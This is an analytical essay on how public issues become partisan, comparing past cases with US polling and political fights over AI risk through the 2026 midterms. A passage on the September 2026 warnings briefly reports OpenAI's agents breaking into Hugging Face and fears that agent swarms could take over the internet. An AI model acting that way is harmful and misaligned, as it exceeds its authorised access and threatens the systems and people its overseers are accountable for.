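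Kahan's *On the Sources of Ordinary Science Knowledge and Extraordinary Science Ignorance* reports that activists lost every ballot measure to require labels on GM food in California, Oregon and Washington, all liberal states, despite spending $25 million. He thinks most people haven't noticed the issue. Fewer than half of Americans know that GM food is already on sale, and only a quarter believe they have ever eaten any.

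This makes GM food a less conclusive test than it first appears. The parties may have held similar views on it because expert disputes don't divide people by party, or because few people were paying attention.

Comparing two vaccines comes closer to a controlled test. Hepatitis B and the human papillomavirus (HPV) are both sexually transmitted, and both can cause cancer. Kahan and Landrum (2017), in *A Tale of Two Vaccines*, point out that states across the country required the hepatitis B vaccine for school without controversy. When regulators approved an HPV vaccine in 2006, dozens of state legislatures considered requiring it, and all but one rejected the idea.

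Kahan and Landrum blame two decisions by the manufacturer, Merck. The company sought fast-track approval, which at first limited the vaccine to girls and led to headlines about promiscuity. It also paid for a campaign to have legislatures require the vaccine, instead of leaving the decision to state health boards, which attract little political attention. Groups on the religious right had promised not to oppose the vaccine as long as legislatures did not mandate it.

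Opinion on the HPV vaccine divided more by values than by party. Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, ordered a mandate after the vaccine's maker, Merck, agreed to contribute to his campaigns, and the state legislature overturned it. People who favored traditional gender roles and family autonomy tended to think the vaccine's risks outweighed its benefits, and people with more egalitarian values tended to think the opposite. The two groups moved further apart when they were given balanced scientific information.

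Disagreement among experts can widen divisions over risk. The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group at Yale, describes an experiment in which people with different values came to similar views when they received similar expert advice. When the experts disagreed, people gave more credit to those who seemed to share their values. Expert conflict can therefore divide people by values if the experts appear to belong to opposing camps. Because those values overlap with party, a partisan gap could follow even if no party leader has spoken.

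Kahan and Landrum's explanation is plausible, but they constructed it after the fact. The two vaccines' histories differed in several ways, so nobody can tell whether the girls-only approval or the lobbying contributed more to the fight over the HPV vaccine, or whether the fight would have happened anyway.

### Whether a gap can close again

Agreement among leaders has not closed the partisan gap on nuclear power. The Trump administration and members of both parties in Congress support expanding it, according to Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025). Between 2020 and 2025, the share in favor of more nuclear plants rose by 15 points among Democrats and 16 among Republicans, leaving the gap almost unchanged.

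The size of the gap depends heavily on the question. The next table adds results from Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* and *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026), and Pew Research Center's *Americans' Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026).

| View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favor the use of nuclear energy (Gallup, 2025) | 46% | 74% | −28 |
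| Favor more nuclear plants (Pew, 2025) | 52% | 69% | −17 |
| The government should encourage nuclear power (Pew, 2026) | 38% | 54% | −16 |
| The country should put more emphasis on it (Gallup, 2026) | 42% | 52% | −10 |

The trends also differ between polls. On Gallup's question about emphasis, support has risen by 10 points among Democrats since 2021 and more slowly among Republicans, which would narrow the gap. On Pew's question about government encouragement, the gap widened from −10 in 2022 to −16 in 2026. Depending on the poll, the parties could appear to be converging or diverging on nuclear power.

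Democrats have received cues in favor of nuclear power from their own leaders before. Obama announced $8.3 billion in loan guarantees for new plants in February 2010, and public support reached a record 62% the next month, according to Electricity Forum's *Support for nuclear power hits new high*. But Democratic support for using nuclear energy has never exceeded 54% in Gallup's polls since 1994. The issue still divides Democrats, although New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, has backed new plants, according to the Washington Examiner's *Support for nuclear power surges amid electricity price hikes* (2025).

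By contrast, the parties divided over wind and solar power during the same years, despite earlier broad support in both. In 2020, 65% of Republicans told Pew that developing renewable energy should take priority over fossil fuels. By March 2026, 28% said so, compared with 83% of Democrats.

Comparing renewables with nuclear power is useful because both cases involve the same voters over the same period. The parties' views moved together on nuclear power, where leaders mostly agreed. Their views moved apart on renewables as leaders disagreed, with Trump cutting many of the subsidies introduced under Biden. The leaders' disagreement may not fully explain this split, since Republicans also came to think less of the environmental benefits of wind and solar power, and many consider them expensive and unreliable. But Republicans may have learned some of those criticisms from their leaders.

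Partisan gaps can also outlast the disputes that produced them. Campaigning and news coverage about stem cells declined after Obama expanded federal funding in 2009. Yet in 2012, 72% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans called stem cell research morally acceptable (Center for Genetics and Society, *America*, 2012). In 2026, 75% and 48% did (Miami Herald, *American Acceptance of Birth Control, Babies Outside Marriage Plummets*), a gap of 27 points, the same as in 2007.

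A partisan gap can shrink somewhat after an election. *Stem Cells Divide Republicans and Democrats* (McMurray, 2004) reported that 76% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans wanted to ease or remove the limits on stem cell funding in October 2004. By the following May, support had fallen to 60% among Democrats and barely changed among Republicans, so the gap fell from 39 points to 24. Sampling error would not usually produce a drop that large, but the gap was back up to 27 points by 2007. No wide gap closed completely on any of the five issues.

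### The disputes that researchers overlook

Researchers mostly study issues that have already divided the public. Kahan calls this "selecting on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases by the outcome they are trying to explain. Suppose, hypothetically, that party leaders take opposed positions on 20 of 100 issues, and that the public divides on 10 of those 20 and on no others. A researcher who looks only at the 10 divided issues will find opposed leaders every time, and could easily conclude that opposed leaders always divide the public, when in this example they do so only half the time.

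Most risks do not divide the parties. Kahan reports a 2014 survey of 1,800 Americans that compared their political outlook with how dangerous they thought various things were. The correlation was between −0.50 and −0.65 for global warming, private gun ownership and fracking, with people on the left seeing more danger. It was between −0.11 and 0.04 for six other risks, including GM food, artificial sweeteners and cell phone radiation. Nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small materials, was one of the six, even though environmental activists had warned about it for a decade.

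Kahan uses these cases to argue that misinformation campaigns can't explain why people divide, because activists also spread misinformation about GM food without dividing the public. This goes a little too far, because misinformation might divide people only when a party repeats it. The lack of party support would then explain why GM food didn't become divisive. Still, anyone who blames misinformation for the division over climate change has to explain why it didn't divide people on other issues.

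Moral unease about a technology doesn't produce a partisan gap by itself. Cloning raises some of the same moral objections as stem cell research, but 27% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans considered cloning animals morally acceptable in 2026, according to Catholic World Report's *Gallup poll* (2026). Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* found that the parties were similarly opposed to cloning humans.

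Some risks remain nonpartisan even when the people campaigning about them are associated with a party. Kennedy's movement, Make America Healthy Again, campaigns against chemicals in food and became part of the Trump administration's program in 2025. AgroLatam's *Public Support Slips for MAHA Health Campaign* (2025) reported that, among people who had heard of the movement, the share of Democrats with a very positive view of it fell by 16 points between May and August that year, while the share of Republicans hardly changed. But the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that nearly the same share of each party wanted to ban the weedkiller glyphosate in April 2026, 70% of Republicans and 69% of Democrats. In a KFF (2026) poll that month, neither party had a clear lead on food safety, with 31% of voters trusting Democrats more and 27% trusting Republicans more, whereas Democrats led by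 16 points on vaccine policy.

The five issues in the first table are not a random sample either. They are well known and pollsters asked about them repeatedly, and such issues are probably more likely to have become political. The comparison can show that a given condition is not enough to divide the parties, or that a gap can persist, but not how often either happens.

### Where AI resembles these cases

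Many people had few settled opinions about either COVID-19 or AI when prominent politicians began to speak about them. In both cases, the public also relies on experts who start out without a party label, as Fauci did. Unlike COVID-19, AI didn't arrive as a single emergency that required everyone to change their behavior at once.

As with childhood vaccines, people can disagree about how safe AI is and still support some of the same rules.

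Like stem cell research, AI could lead to medical progress and raises fears that scientists are going too far. Republican officeholders have disagreed about AI, as they did about stem cells in 2001.

Like nuclear power, AI offers everyday benefits, could cause a catastrophe, and needs large facilities that neighbors may not want. Technology companies now also want nuclear power for their AI data centers. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 59% of Republicans favored a nuclear plant in their own area and 59% of Democrats opposed one, a wider partisan gap than on nuclear power's place in national energy policy.

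AI most resembles GM food in that experts are more optimistic than the public and people in both parties are concerned. But hardly anyone knows when they are eating GM food, whereas people generally know when they are using a chatbot. AI also resembles the HPV vaccine in that companies with a lot of money at stake take part in the argument, and legislatures decide much of it in public.

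## Who disagrees about AI risk in public, and how far by party

For most of the past decade, the people who argued in public about AI risk did not divide by party. Most were scientists and company leaders, and the few politicians who took an interest usually worked with colleagues from the other party. This began to change in 2023 and changed quickly in 2026, though much more clearly among Democrats and in the White House than among Republicans in Congress.

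### 2015 to 2022: open letters and bipartisan bills

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter calling for research on how to keep AI safe and beneficial. The physicist Stephen Hawking, the businessman Elon Musk and many AI researchers signed it. A second letter that July called for a ban on autonomous weapons. Neither letter was tied to a political party, and few politicians were talking about AI risk yet.

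When politicians took up AI, they mostly worked across party lines. The House of Representatives formed an AI caucus in 2017 and the Senate formed one in 2019, and state legislators introduced nearly 150 AI bills between 2019 and 2022. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, examines why some of these bills won support from both parties and others did not.

A survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022 found that about two-thirds wanted to start regulating AI without waiting, with no clear difference by party. When asked to choose, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, rather than that its benefits were tremendous and the risks manageable. The parties differed more over how to regulate AI. Among Democrats, 67% favored formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans,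 while 53% of Republicans preferred looser oversight.

The gap also depended on what the AI was used for. The table shows the share of legislators who thought the risks of each use outweighed the benefits.

| Use of AI | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% | 36 |
| Police work | 51% | 18% | 33 |
| Automating jobs | 30% | 18% | 12 |
| Personalized recommendations, as on social media | 53% | 48% | 5 |
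| Self-driving vehicles | 28% | 31% | −3 |

Only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans took part, so the margin of error on each gap is around 18 points. The first two gaps are the only ones clearly larger than chance would produce, and they probably reflect older disagreements about the police and the military. Just 2% of invited legislators responded, so the sample may lean toward people who already cared about AI.

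Jacobson and colleagues name four things that can turn a new issue partisan: how lawmakers define the problem, what policy tool they propose, which groups take part, and which existing policy area the issue becomes attached to. They illustrate these with four state laws.

In 2019, an Idaho Republican proposed regulating the software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. His bill originally required proof that the software was free of bias. Opponents disputed that racial bias was a problem, so he dropped that requirement and asked only that the public be able to inspect how the software worked. The bill then passed unanimously, because everyone could accept it once it treated the problem as secrecy instead of racism.

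In Illinois, bipartisan support for regulating AI in hiring weakened slightly when lawmakers added a reporting requirement. In 2019, both parties supported a law requiring employers to tell job applicants, and get their consent, before using AI to assess video interviews. Two years later, a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against an amendment requiring some of those employers to report applicants' race to the state.

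Colorado passed AI laws in 2021 and 2022, and only the first vote followed party lines. The 2021 bill addressed discrimination in insurance pricing. Ten insurance associations opposed it or asked for large changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified. The 2022 bill limited facial recognition. Six academics spoke in favor and only two witnesses spoke against, one of them from Clearview AI, which sells the technology. Some of the Republicans who had fought the insurance bill voted for the facial recognition bill. It covered schools as well as the police, which Jacobson and colleagues think kept it from becoming another fight about policing. They call this "subsystem shopping", where a bill's supporters look for the policy area with the least partisan resistance.

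The four triggers are a useful checklist, but four cases can't show which of them matters most. Colorado's insurance bill combined race, new duties for business and a fight between industry and civil rights groups. The facial recognition law mainly restricted government, which alone may appeal to Republicans. The researchers also looked only at bills that became law, so they left out any that partisan conflict blocked. None of the four laws dealt with loss of control or extinction.

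Jacobson and colleagues also warn that early agreement on AI may have been a "pseudo-consensus". A Republican could vote for a weak rule to prevent a stronger one, while a Democrat could vote for the same rule as a first step toward a stronger one. They would vote the same way only until someone proposed going further.

The partisan gap among local US officials over regulating AI probably narrowed after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In the surveys behind *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, support for regulation rose between spring 2022 and spring 2023 from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans, which halved the gap from 32 points to 16. The size of the narrowing is uncertain because each survey used a separate sample of about 500 officials, so the change in the gap has a margin of error of roughly 11 points.

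### 2023 and 2024: scientists split in public

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published another open letter, asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio signed it. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not, but they signed the statement on extinction two months later.

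Other scientists rejected both documents. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought the fear of extinction was far-fetched. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other researchers who study the harms of existing AI objected that talk of a distant catastrophe distracted from what companies were already doing to workers and the public. Neither objection was tied to a party. A Republican who disliked regulation could quote LeCun, and a Democrat who distrusted large companies could quote Gebru, but few politicians were doing either.

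Party leaders then began to take positions on policy. President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, and Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal it. That was a clear party cue, though probably not many voters noticed it.

The largest fight over AI in 2024 took place inside the Democratic Party. California's Democratic-controlled legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the most powerful models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic House speaker, opposed the bill, while Elon Musk, who was by then campaigning for Trump, supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it.

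### 2025: the fight over state laws

Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025. The next month, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. The administration renamed the government's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Republicans disagreed more about whether states should be free to regulate AI. In May 2025 the House passed a large tax and spending bill that would also have blocked most state AI laws for ten years. No Democrat voted for it. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the AI provision.

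Neither vote measures opinion on AI very well. The House was voting on taxes and Medicaid as much as on AI. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas had championed the moratorium but voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed and the provision was clearly going to fail. The Senate vote shows that many Republicans would not fight for the moratorium, but not necessarily that they opposed it.

In December Trump tried to get much of the same result without Congress by signing an executive order that told his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, argue that the order put the president on the side of the technology companies and against the populists in his own coalition. Their essay is partly advocacy, because they favor regulation and were urging candidates to run on it.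 But they were right that the order clashed with what both Republican and Democratic states were doing, and that opponents of data centers included both progressives and Trump voters.

### 2026: the companies ask for a slowdown and Trump refuses

By 2026 the administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic, one of the companies that warned most about AI. The Pentagon tried to label the company a security risk, and the government temporarily banned one of its more advanced models, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). The dispute could make Anthropic's warnings seem partisan, as may have happened to Anthony Fauci's advice during the pandemic.

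Besides politicians and executives, the prominent voices included Pope Leo XIV, who devoted an encyclical, a formal letter on Catholic teaching, to AI in May. He belongs to no American party, and many Catholics vote for each major party.

The most widely reported warning came from Jacob Coxon, a little-known researcher. On September 8 he resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had also worked, was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than one in ten.

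Hopkins (2026) reported in a personal newsletter, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, that Coxon's post had 104 million views by the next day and that the Wall Street Journal had covered it within hours. A view on X can mean only that somebody scrolled past. But CBS, the BBC, the Guardian and Axios all picked up Hubinger's estimate, according to SmarterArticles, so people who never use X could easily have heard the estimate.

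At first the reaction did not follow party lines. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reported that AI researchers backed the warning and the Pentagon rejected it. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quoted Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, as saying that people in technology don't usually quit because their work could end humanity.

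Four days after Coxon's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower development. He cited AI's growing ability to build its successors and the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the benefits of slowing down outweighed the drawbacks and asked the government to help with international coordination. Musk also called for a slowdown.

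Trump responded the next day, telling reporters in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" for them (MPR News, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). On September 14, he wrote on social media that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX" and that efforts to limit the technology were a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China. He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

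In the same series of posts, Trump suggested that the people asking for guardrails had also warned about climate change, which he called a hoax as well. Jacobson and colleagues would recognize this as attaching a new issue to an old, very partisan one. A Republican with no opinion about AI could now base one on their existing views about climate change.

Trump's actions on AI have been less absolute than his posts. He issued a fuller AI order of his own in June, and Sen. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said the administration was already doing some informal testing of advanced AI. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) described an administration quietly split over whether to rein in the technology. Most voters probably heard the word "hoax" but little about the testing.

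The industry was divided too. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, thought the risks were overblown, and when Trump phoned him during a podcast interview, the two agreed on air that there was too much alarm. Altman had met Trump the week before, on the sidelines of the Republican midterm convention, and he regularly talks to lawmakers in both parties. The companies asking for a slowdown were apparently trying not to become allies of the Democrats.

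### Where Congress stood

Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in mid-September that neither party had settled on a plan. Several bills were competing, and most of the prominent ones had a sponsor from each party.

| Sponsors | What the bill would do |
|---|---|
| Sens. Josh Hawley (R) and Richard Blumenthal (D) | Set up an Energy Department program to test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control |
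| Reps. Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) | Make large developers publish how they handle catastrophic risks, and block state laws on AI development for three years |
| Reps. Nathaniel Moran (R) and Ted Lieu (D) | Require a "kill switch" in powerful models, and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns |
| Sens. John Thune (R) and Amy Klobuchar (D) | Not yet published, but builds on their earlier bill on AI innovation and accountability |
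| Sen. Bernie Sanders (independent) and Rep. Greg Casar (D) | Ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development |

In *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, Solender (2026) took these efforts as a sign that alarm about AI was bringing the parties together. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that the summer's hacking incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about what AI agents could do, and asked for a vote on their bill. Two other House members, one from each party, were founding a caucus that planned to start work on federal rules.

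Republican leaders controlled whether a bill with two sponsors got a vote. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could regulate themselves and slow down if they wanted to, but a moratorium would make the country lose its lead over China. He indicated that the House would not act before the election. Thune, the Senate majority leader, called his own bill the right approach but did not promise that it would advance. His deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect a vote.

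Many other Republicans rejected Trump's description of the danger. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who in 2025 cast the only vote to keep the moratorium on state AI laws, objected to the word "hoax", though he still wanted regulation to start with the industry. More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Raw Story, citing Politico, also wrote in *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026) that Hawley's "populist push" was exposing a split in the party.

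Raw Story leans left and has an interest in reporting Republican splits, but its reporters also found many Republicans who sided with Trump. In *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), Republicans on Capitol Hill dismissed the warnings as a money grab. They seemed comfortable with the technology but deeply suspicious of the largest companies building it. The more Republicans distrust company leaders such as Altman and Amodei, the less those leaders' warnings will persuade them.

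Democrats disagreed mostly about remedies. Chris Van Hollen, a senator from Maryland, wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were mandatory safeguards and a testing regime, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed a light-touch law and any override of state laws by a weak federal standard. Some Democrats disliked the Obernolte and Trahan bill because it would override state laws on AI development. But Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, held up Trahan's work as an example of what Democrats were doing on AI.

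Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, disagree on most issues, but both spoke at the Pro-Human AI Assembly in Washington.

### The midterms and the money behind them

The midterm campaign put Republican candidates in an uncomfortable position. Mike Rogers, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, called for slowing AI development so the government could catch up, and for a one-year moratorium on new data centers in the state. His opponent, El-Sayed, still argued that Rogers would put Trump's wishes ahead of voters' interests. ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026) also describes Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate in Texas, who had sued social media companies and wanted limits on chatbots for minors but hadn't commented on the companies' safety warnings.

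In Ohio, the Republican senator Jon Husted was sponsoring a bill to make data centers pay for their utility use. His Democratic opponent, Sherrod Brown, still called him "the face of data centers" and beat him. Candidates like Husted and Rogers may have struggled to get their own positions across because their opponents kept reminding voters of Trump's position. Trump had written in August that communities opposing data centers "want to be backwards and poor".

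Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) cites Associated Press reports that at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts changed hands. Voters also approved bans or restrictions on data centers in at least 38 places. But Hashim, who covers AI politics full time, doubted in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI had decided many votes outside those ballot measures and a few local races. Prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption hurt Republicans more.

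AI industry money supported candidates from both parties. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers such as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It supported candidates who favored light regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that wanted stronger safeguards. Both groups backed Republicans and Democrats because they wanted allies whichever party won.

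Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), a summary of a column by the technology journalist Casey Newton, concludes that pro-AI super PACs and Musk got almost nothing for their money. It mentions nearly half a billion dollars, which may be Musk's spending alone or the combined total. Musk's spending should not be treated as spending on AI, because he gives to Republicans for many reasons and in September had sided with Amodei and Altman against Trump.

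Democrats who may run for president in 2028 have been talking more about technology. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reports an analysis of nearly 30,000 posts on X and 3,868 press releases by 21 possible candidates, including Newsom, who had vetoed California's safety bill two years earlier. Between January and mid-October, their mentions of technology nearly quadrupled on X and nearly tripled in press releases. Reset Tech, a nonprofit that campaigns for regulation, paid for the analysis, which didn't count Republicans' posts for comparison. It also measured talk about technology in general, and the press releases dealt most with data centers and phone bans in schools, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean these Democrats were talking more about losing control of AI.

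After the election, Wilkins (2026) reported in *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation* that incoming Democrats were preparing a series of new rules for the industry. Casar called the results an early tremor of a bigger AI earthquake. Sen. Ed Markey joked that Democrats would issue so many subpoenas that they would need new forests for the paper. Lieu had already proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI to Democratic leaders, in case the party won the House.

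### Between the parties or within them

People who think AI risk is already a partisan issue can point to each party's most visible politicians. The Republican president calls the danger a hoax and compares it to climate change, and the Republican speaker says the companies can police themselves. Likely Democratic presidential candidates are competing to criticize the industry. These politicians get far more coverage than the sponsors of a House bill. By late October, only New York, which Democrats run, had passed a data center moratorium, although legislators in Republican states had proposed them too.

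The positions of almost everyone else support the view that the conflict still cuts across the parties. Republican senators, candidates and lawmakers contradicted Trump within days on an issue he had made personal. Gov. Ron DeSantis of Florida has been among the loudest supporters of letting states regulate. Four of the five bills in the table have a Republican sponsor, and company leaders are on both sides.

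The second case better describes what politicians think, while the first better describes what voters are likely to hear. Bipartisan bills are also weaker evidence than they look, for the reason Jacobson and colleagues give. A testing program is easy to agree on, but nobody yet knows how many Republicans would vote to let the government shut down a model, or how many Democrats would accept a law that overrides their own states.

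The clearest division over whether the danger is real is within the Republican Party, because most Democrats who spoke up took the warnings seriously. Both parties are divided on how to regulate AI. The dispute over data centers comes closest to a conflict between the parties, with Democrats campaigning against Trump's position and many Republican candidates trying to avoid defending it.

This is fairly close to where climate change stood in the 2000s, when a wide partisan gap opened despite a mixed Republican message. On AI, however, the clearest Republican voice is the sitting president, which could make a gap open faster. But Trump's term ends in January 2029, and his party has not committed to his view as it later did on climate policy. A Republican nominee who sounded like Hawley or DeSantis could move the party the other way.

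The next Congress should provide better evidence than sponsors and speeches. Hashim expected Democrats to hold perhaps 56 seats in the Senate and as many as 261 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a law on AI would then need at least four Republican senators. Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump can also veto it, though Hashim thought he might sign one. If every member voted and all the Democrats backed the bill, overriding a veto would take 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House.

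## What polls since 2015 show, overall and by party

Republicans used to worry about AI more than Democrats did. By June 2025 the parties were equally worried, and in most polls since then Democrats have been more worried. The change began well before President Trump's September 2026 posts calling the danger a hoax, so they may have added to it but could not have started it.

### Worry since 2015

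Before ChatGPT, pollsters asked about AI only occasionally. In Monmouth University polls, the share of Americans who were at least somewhat worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race rose from 44% in 2015 to 55% in early 2023. The political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans in June 2018 and found that 41% supported developing AI and 22% opposed it. But 82% thought that AI and robots needed careful management, so the public wanted some control over AI before politicians began arguing about it.

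Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked every year how the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel.

| Survey | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| Summer 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
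| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the rise in concern came between December 2022 and summer 2023, while ChatGPT was becoming famous. Pew Research Center (2026) notes that its 2021 question was worded slightly differently, first describing AI as computer programs designed to learn human tasks. The 2022 survey used the current wording and got almost the same result as the 2021 survey, so the change in wording can't explain the later jump.

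Overall concern about AI has stayed within two points since 2023, but it has moved sharply in opposite directions in different age groups. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

Worry about jobs also kept rising. The share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. On a similar question from Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share rose from 56% to 70% in less than a year. A question about overall feelings can evidently miss a change in a particular fear.

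### How the parties drew level

In Pew's 2021 and 2023 surveys, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI, according to Tech Brew (2025). By 2025 the difference had disappeared (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). The Republican figure for 2021 in the table is an estimate based on the 15-point difference Tech Brew reported.

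| Survey | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | about 46% | about −15 |
| 2023 | 46% | 59% | −13 |
| 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 |

Between 2021 and 2023, concern rose by a similar amount in both parties. Over the next two years it kept rising among Democrats but fell among Republicans, so the change in the gap was

(51 − 46) − (50 − 59) = 5 + 9 = 14 points

For surveys as large as Pew's, the margin of error on such a change is only about 5 points.

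The gap between the parties shrank from 13 points to 1, so they became less polarized on this question. They agreed that June, in what Tech Brew called a rare consensus. But they had converged by moving in opposite directions, so there is little reason to expect the agreement to last.

### Small gaps at first, then larger ones

Other surveys before September 2026 also found the parties fairly close on how dangerous AI is. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues) describes an April 2025 University of Massachusetts Amherst poll in which majorities of both parties thought AI would threaten the future of humanity. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) describes an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults for the University of Wisconsin–Madison, which found AI to be "a relatively nonpartisan issue". The university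 had found much the same in 2022.

In February 2026, Pew asked 5,119 adults what AI would do to society over the next 20 years (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI's effects over the next 10 years in a spring survey and a summer survey, each of about 1,300 adults (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The table also includes the September polls from YouGov and AP-NORC.

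| View | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will threaten humanity's future (Eichen and colleagues) | April 2025 | 60% | 53% | 7 |
| AI is risky for society, top two of five answers (Eom and colleagues) | October 2025 | 49% | 47% | 2 |
| AI will be bad for society (Gottfried and colleagues) | February 2026 | 43% | 37% | 6 |
| AI will be bad for the US (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | Summer 2026 | 41% | 36% | 5 |
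| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov) | September 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 |

The table can't show that the September warnings and Trump's reply opened a gap of more than 20 points between the parties within weeks, because the September questions differ from the earlier ones. People who say AI is developing too fast may be criticizing the companies or the government as well as describing a danger. In AP-NORC's poll, 64% of all adults said AI is developing too fast, about the same as the two-thirds in Gottfried and colleagues' survey seven months earlier. If the events of September changed the parties' views on this question, the changes must have roughly canceled out.

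YouGov's figures count only people who called the risks "very" serious. Counting only the strongest answer can change a gap, but probably not enough to explain this one. In Annenberg's summer survey, doing so would narrow the gap on whether AI will hurt employment from 16 points to 11 and widen the gap on opposition to local data centers from 15 points to 18.

The gap between the parties also depends on how pollsters count independents. Pew counts independents who lean toward a party as members of it, while YouGov reports independents separately. In YouGov's poll, independents fell between the parties, at 45%, so counting leaners as partisans would probably have narrowed the gap somewhat.

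The gap over whether AI might destroy humanity was much smaller in September. In that month's Politico poll, Kamala Harris's voters were only 10 points more likely than Trump's to see at least a moderate risk of it. The partisan gap in beliefs about danger therefore probably grew during 2026, but it is hard to say by how much, and it may have grown more over how urgent the danger is than over whether it exists.

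### Which harm and which remedy

Annenberg's surveys also asked about particular effects of AI. The table shows the share of respondents in the summer survey who expected a negative effect over the next 10 years.

| Area | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 58% | 37% | 21 |
| Jobs | 66% | 50% | 16 |
| Education and skills | 46% | 33% | 13 |
| Accuracy of news and information online | 57% | 45% | 12 |
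| Privacy and data security | 74% | 65% | 9 |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 57% | 9 |

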